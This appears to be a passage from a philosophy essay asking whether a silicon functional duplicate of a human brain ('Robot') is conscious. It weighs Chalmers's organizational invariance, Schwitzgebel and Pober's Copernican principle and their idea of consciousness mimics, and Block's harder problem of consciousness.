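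Not everyone who holds a biological view can give this reply. A dualist who thinks that neural tissue produces experience, but that experience causes nothing, can't say that experience shaped our judgments. She has to suppose that a law of nature pairs experiences with judgments correctly. But a dualist who accepts Chalmers's conclusion and also thinks that experience causes nothing needs such a law too. Organizational invariance implies only that functional isomorphs have the same experiences. It would still be true in a world where everyone who judged a colour to be vivid, human or silicon, experienced a faint one. To exclude that world, a functionalist has to add a claim about which experiences accompany which judgments, and a defender of a biological view can add the same claim for living brains.

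These points affect how much an undecided person should learn from the fact that ordinary people are right about their experience. Suppose she compares the claim that experience depends only on organization with the claim that it also depends on living tissue, and initially gives each a 50% probability. Neither claim implies whether people's judgments will be accurate, so she has to estimate how likely accuracy would be if each were true. The probabilities in the table are invented.

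| Her estimate | Accuracy is this likely if only organization matters | Accuracy is this likely if tissue matters too | New probability that only organization matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts the argument from luck | 0.99 | 0.33 | 75% |
| She also accepts Block's reply | 0.99 | 0.90 | 52% |
| She notices that organization doesn't guarantee accuracy either | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |

If the argument from luck had worked, the accuracy of ordinary people would have been good evidence about Robot. The argument does count against biological views on which experience has no effects, but it counts equally against functionalist views of that kind.

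Some luck may remain even if Block is right. If many materials could play the roles neurons play, but only a few of them give rise to experience, we are lucky to be made of one of those few.

### The Copernican principle

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) think we shouldn't assume that we have been lucky in this way. Cosmologists assume, as a Copernican principle, that we don't occupy a specially favoured place in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober propose that we aren't specially privileged with respect to consciousness either, at least among behaviourally sophisticated beings. Such beings are capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever is going on inside them.

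They assume that such beings have evolved or will evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, which is about once for every billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be extremely lucky, and we shouldn't believe that without evidence. The principle is only a default, and a good theory of consciousness could one day show that neurons are special.

Schwitzgebel and Pober say that the principle applies only to groups whose other members we have no independent reason to regard as different from us in consciousness. We are special among things that contain carbon, for example, since coal contains carbon and isn't conscious, so the principle doesn't apply to that group.

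In a companion paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel use the principle to argue that consciousness can occur in very different materials. They start from the claim that alien life will vary in its chemistry rather than from neuron replacement, because they think an exact silicon substitute for a neuron is probably impossible. Alien life might, for example, build its proteins from different amino acids, or develop in sulphuric acid and make wide use of silicon alongside carbon. They suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of behaviourally sophisticated species were, and less so if 20% were. If at least 200 of a thousand such species are conscious, they are unlikely to all share our chemistry.

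This is a serious argument against anyone who thinks that experience requires the particular chemistry of neurons on Earth. But Seth, who thinks that only living things are conscious, can accept all of it, because the aliens are alive, however strange their chemistry, and Robot isn't.

To get from aliens to Robot, we would need a further principle about what separates conscious beings from the rest. Schwitzgebel and Pober say in the published paper that if some sophisticated beings lack consciousness, we should expect an important difference between them and the conscious ones. Being alive could be that difference. In the companion paper, Pober and Schwitzgebel make the stronger claim that we should expect an important *functional* deficit in the beings that lack consciousness. Robot has no functional deficit, so this version supports the view that he is conscious. But someone with a biological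 view has no reason to accept it, because she thinks a difference in material could matter without any difference in function. Only the weaker version is neutral between the two sides, and it doesn't settle whether Robot is conscious.

Robot is also a copy, and Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for many copies. They call a system a consciousness mimic if it has features that suggest consciousness and the best explanation of those features is that they resemble a conscious being's features for an audience. For example, people who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone, but a toy is designed to say it because children will recognize the word, so we can't infer that the toy means to greet anyone. A mimic might still be conscious, but we would need other evidence.

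On this definition, a mimic must resemble the original in order to affect an audience that treats the copied feature as a sign of consciousness. Copying alone isn't enough, so whether a silicon isomorph is a mimic depends on why it was built.

| Origin of the silicon isomorph | Is it a consciousness mimic? | Does the Copernican default apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers copied a person to impress visitors | Yes | No, its behaviour isn't enough |
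| Surgeons replaced a patient's neurons to keep her well | Probably not, because the chips match the neurons for the patient's benefit | Yes, unless her new material gives us a specific reason for doubt |
| It evolved by itself on another planet | No | Yes, with the same proviso |

The three isomorphs could be physically identical. We can still treat them differently without contradiction, because the question is what we can infer from their behaviour, and a system's history can affect that. But if the evolved one is conscious, a physical duplicate in an exhibition hall presumably is too. So the principle could indirectly support Robot's consciousness if we had reason to expect silicon isomorphs of human beings to evolve somewhere. We have no such reason. Pober and Schwitzgebel, citing chemists, report that life with a silicon backbone instead of a carbon one is "almost certainly impossible",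 and a neuron-by-neuron match with a human brain would be a further coincidence.

The surgeons' patient is the closest to Chalmers's case. She doesn't fit the definition of a mimic, but this removes only one reason for doubt. In slides from a talk, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say their present arguments don't apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry. Having no audience doesn't make the patient's words better evidence, since she would say the same things with or without experience.

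A functionalist could point out that, unlike the toy, she has a memory, plans and a model of herself. Someone with a biological view already grants her all of these and doubts only whether they produce experience when chips support them.

### A theory of human experience

Both sides could also agree to study what experience depends on in human beings and apply the resulting theory to Robot. Block argues that we don't know how any such theory could settle a case like Robot's. He calls this difficulty the harder problem of consciousness, to distinguish it from the hard problem of explaining why a particular brain state comes with a particular experience.

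Block again uses the example of Commander Data, who shares with us only the causal relations that people know from common sense, such as that pain makes people moan, and whatever follows from them. Block thinks that Data's behaviour gives us some reason to believe he is conscious. Other discoveries can weaken such a reason. For instance, we would be less confident that an android was in pain if the state that played the role of pain in it was the one that regulates the pituitary gland in us, without our feeling anything. But Block stipulates that Data's brain has nothing in common with ours that would settle the matter either way. He concludes that we have no good ground for deciding whether Data is conscious, and can't even describe what such a ground would be.

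Searle said that it is a testable empirical question whether other materials have the brain's causal powers. When pressed, he told Block that if he were the machine, he would know whether he was conscious. Block replies that this doesn't make the claim testable in any ordinary sense. He also considers connecting his brain to Data's and seeing through Data's eyes. This might be some evidence that Data has experiences, but Block's own brain could be supplying whatever Data's lacks.

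Laws drawn from human data don't solve the problem. In people, the felt intensity of a stimulus grows as a power of its physical intensity, with a different exponent for each sense. Block says such laws hold for brightness, labour pains, and how full a mouth feels with wads of paper in it. If Data's reports don't fit the law, he may lack experience, or the law may describe only how human brains produce experience. We couldn't tell which without already knowing whether Data is conscious.

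Robot is a better candidate than Data because he has the same organization as a person down to single neurons. His reports follow the power law exactly. But the same problem arises for laws about chemistry. Anaesthetics stop experience in people by acting on molecules in their neurons, but they would do nothing to a chip unless engineers had built in an equivalent response. We can't learn from studying patients under anaesthetic whether those molecules matter for experience itself or only for how human neurons work.

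A theory might instead begin with a feature that every experience must have. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists ten candidates. One is luminosity, which means that anyone who has an experience knows about it or is in a position to know. If luminosity is essential to experience, Joe may be impossible, because he can't find out how faint his experiences are. But Schwitzgebel argues that we can't learn which of the ten features are essential through either introspection or the analysis of concepts. Block thinks that people may have experiences they can't report, which gives him a reason to doubt luminosity that has nothing to do with silicon. And even if luminosity is essential, Robot could lack experience, since luminosity applies only to beings that have experiences.

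The best hope for agreement is a theory that explains human experience by a mechanism other materials could share. Block mentions that human consciousness might involve certain oscillations that could also occur in silicon. If we understood why those oscillations produced experience, a defender of a biological view might accept, without assuming functionalism, that a silicon brain with the same oscillations was conscious. But the theory might equally imply that Robot isn't conscious, since his chips could send all the right signals without the oscillations. Block allows that we may one day have such a theory, but he says we have no idea yet how to find one that covers beings physically very different from us.

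### Do biological views beg the question too?

Functionalists can make the same charge against their opponents. Suppose someone argues that Robot has no experience because experience requires neurons and he has none. She needs a reason to believe that experience requires neurons that doesn't depend on her opinion of Robot. Evidence from ordinary people can't support her premise, just as it couldn't support Chalmers's, because ordinary people all have both neurons and the organization that Robot has.

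Block recognizes this danger even though he is sympathetic to biological views. One could identify consciousness with the complete functional role of our brain states, including the physiological details that Data lacks. Block calls this proposal chauvinist and says it "would beg the question against Commander Data's consciousness". He allows that Data's silicon brain may be some reason to doubt that Data is conscious, but not enough to justify believing that he isn't. He imagines Data replying at his trial that people's inability to conceive of a test for his consciousness doesn't make him a zombie, since he can't conceive of a test for theirs either.

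Brian McLaughlin offered Block an argument for denying that Data is conscious. We are sure that human babies are conscious, though they behave very differently from adults, because they are made of the same material as we are. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it was conscious. McLaughlin infers that material counts for more than function, so once we learn what Data is made of, we should conclude that he isn't conscious.

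McLaughlin isn't begging the question, because he starts from judgments about babies that functionalists also make. His examples show that having a human body is good evidence of experience, but his conclusion also requires that lacking one be good evidence against it, which they don't show. A passport is excellent evidence of citizenship, but many citizens don't have one. Block similarly replies that although our belief in other minds rests partly on shared biology, a being made differently could still have experience in common with us.

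Block also gives a positive reason to take Data's case seriously. If asked whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, Data will answer as we do. We use a complicated space of colour experiences to answer, and something in Data has the same structure. Block thinks that anyone who knows this space from the inside has to consider that Data might know his from the inside too. The same reason applies to Robot, who matches us in much more detail. Someone who dismisses Robot just because he is made of silicon ignores this reason.

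Defenders of biological views usually have reasons that don't depend on Robot, such as Searle's argument about understanding Chinese and Seth's account of how living bodies regulate themselves, though neither of these shows that Robot lacks experience. Someone can also reject Chalmers's argument without claiming that Robot has no experience, and so avoid begging the question. Block is in roughly this position, since he gives computation and biological mechanism a probability of 50% each.

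What an undecided person should assume in the meantime is harder to settle. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that consciousness doesn't require our chemistry, but they disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. His argument is that we treat other materials that way, and it doesn't rely on any biological requirement. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have admitted other materials, we need a specific argument to exclude silicon. Pober's default is sensible for a lump of granite, but Robot gives the undecided person more evidence to consider than granite does, and she would need a further reason to disregard it.
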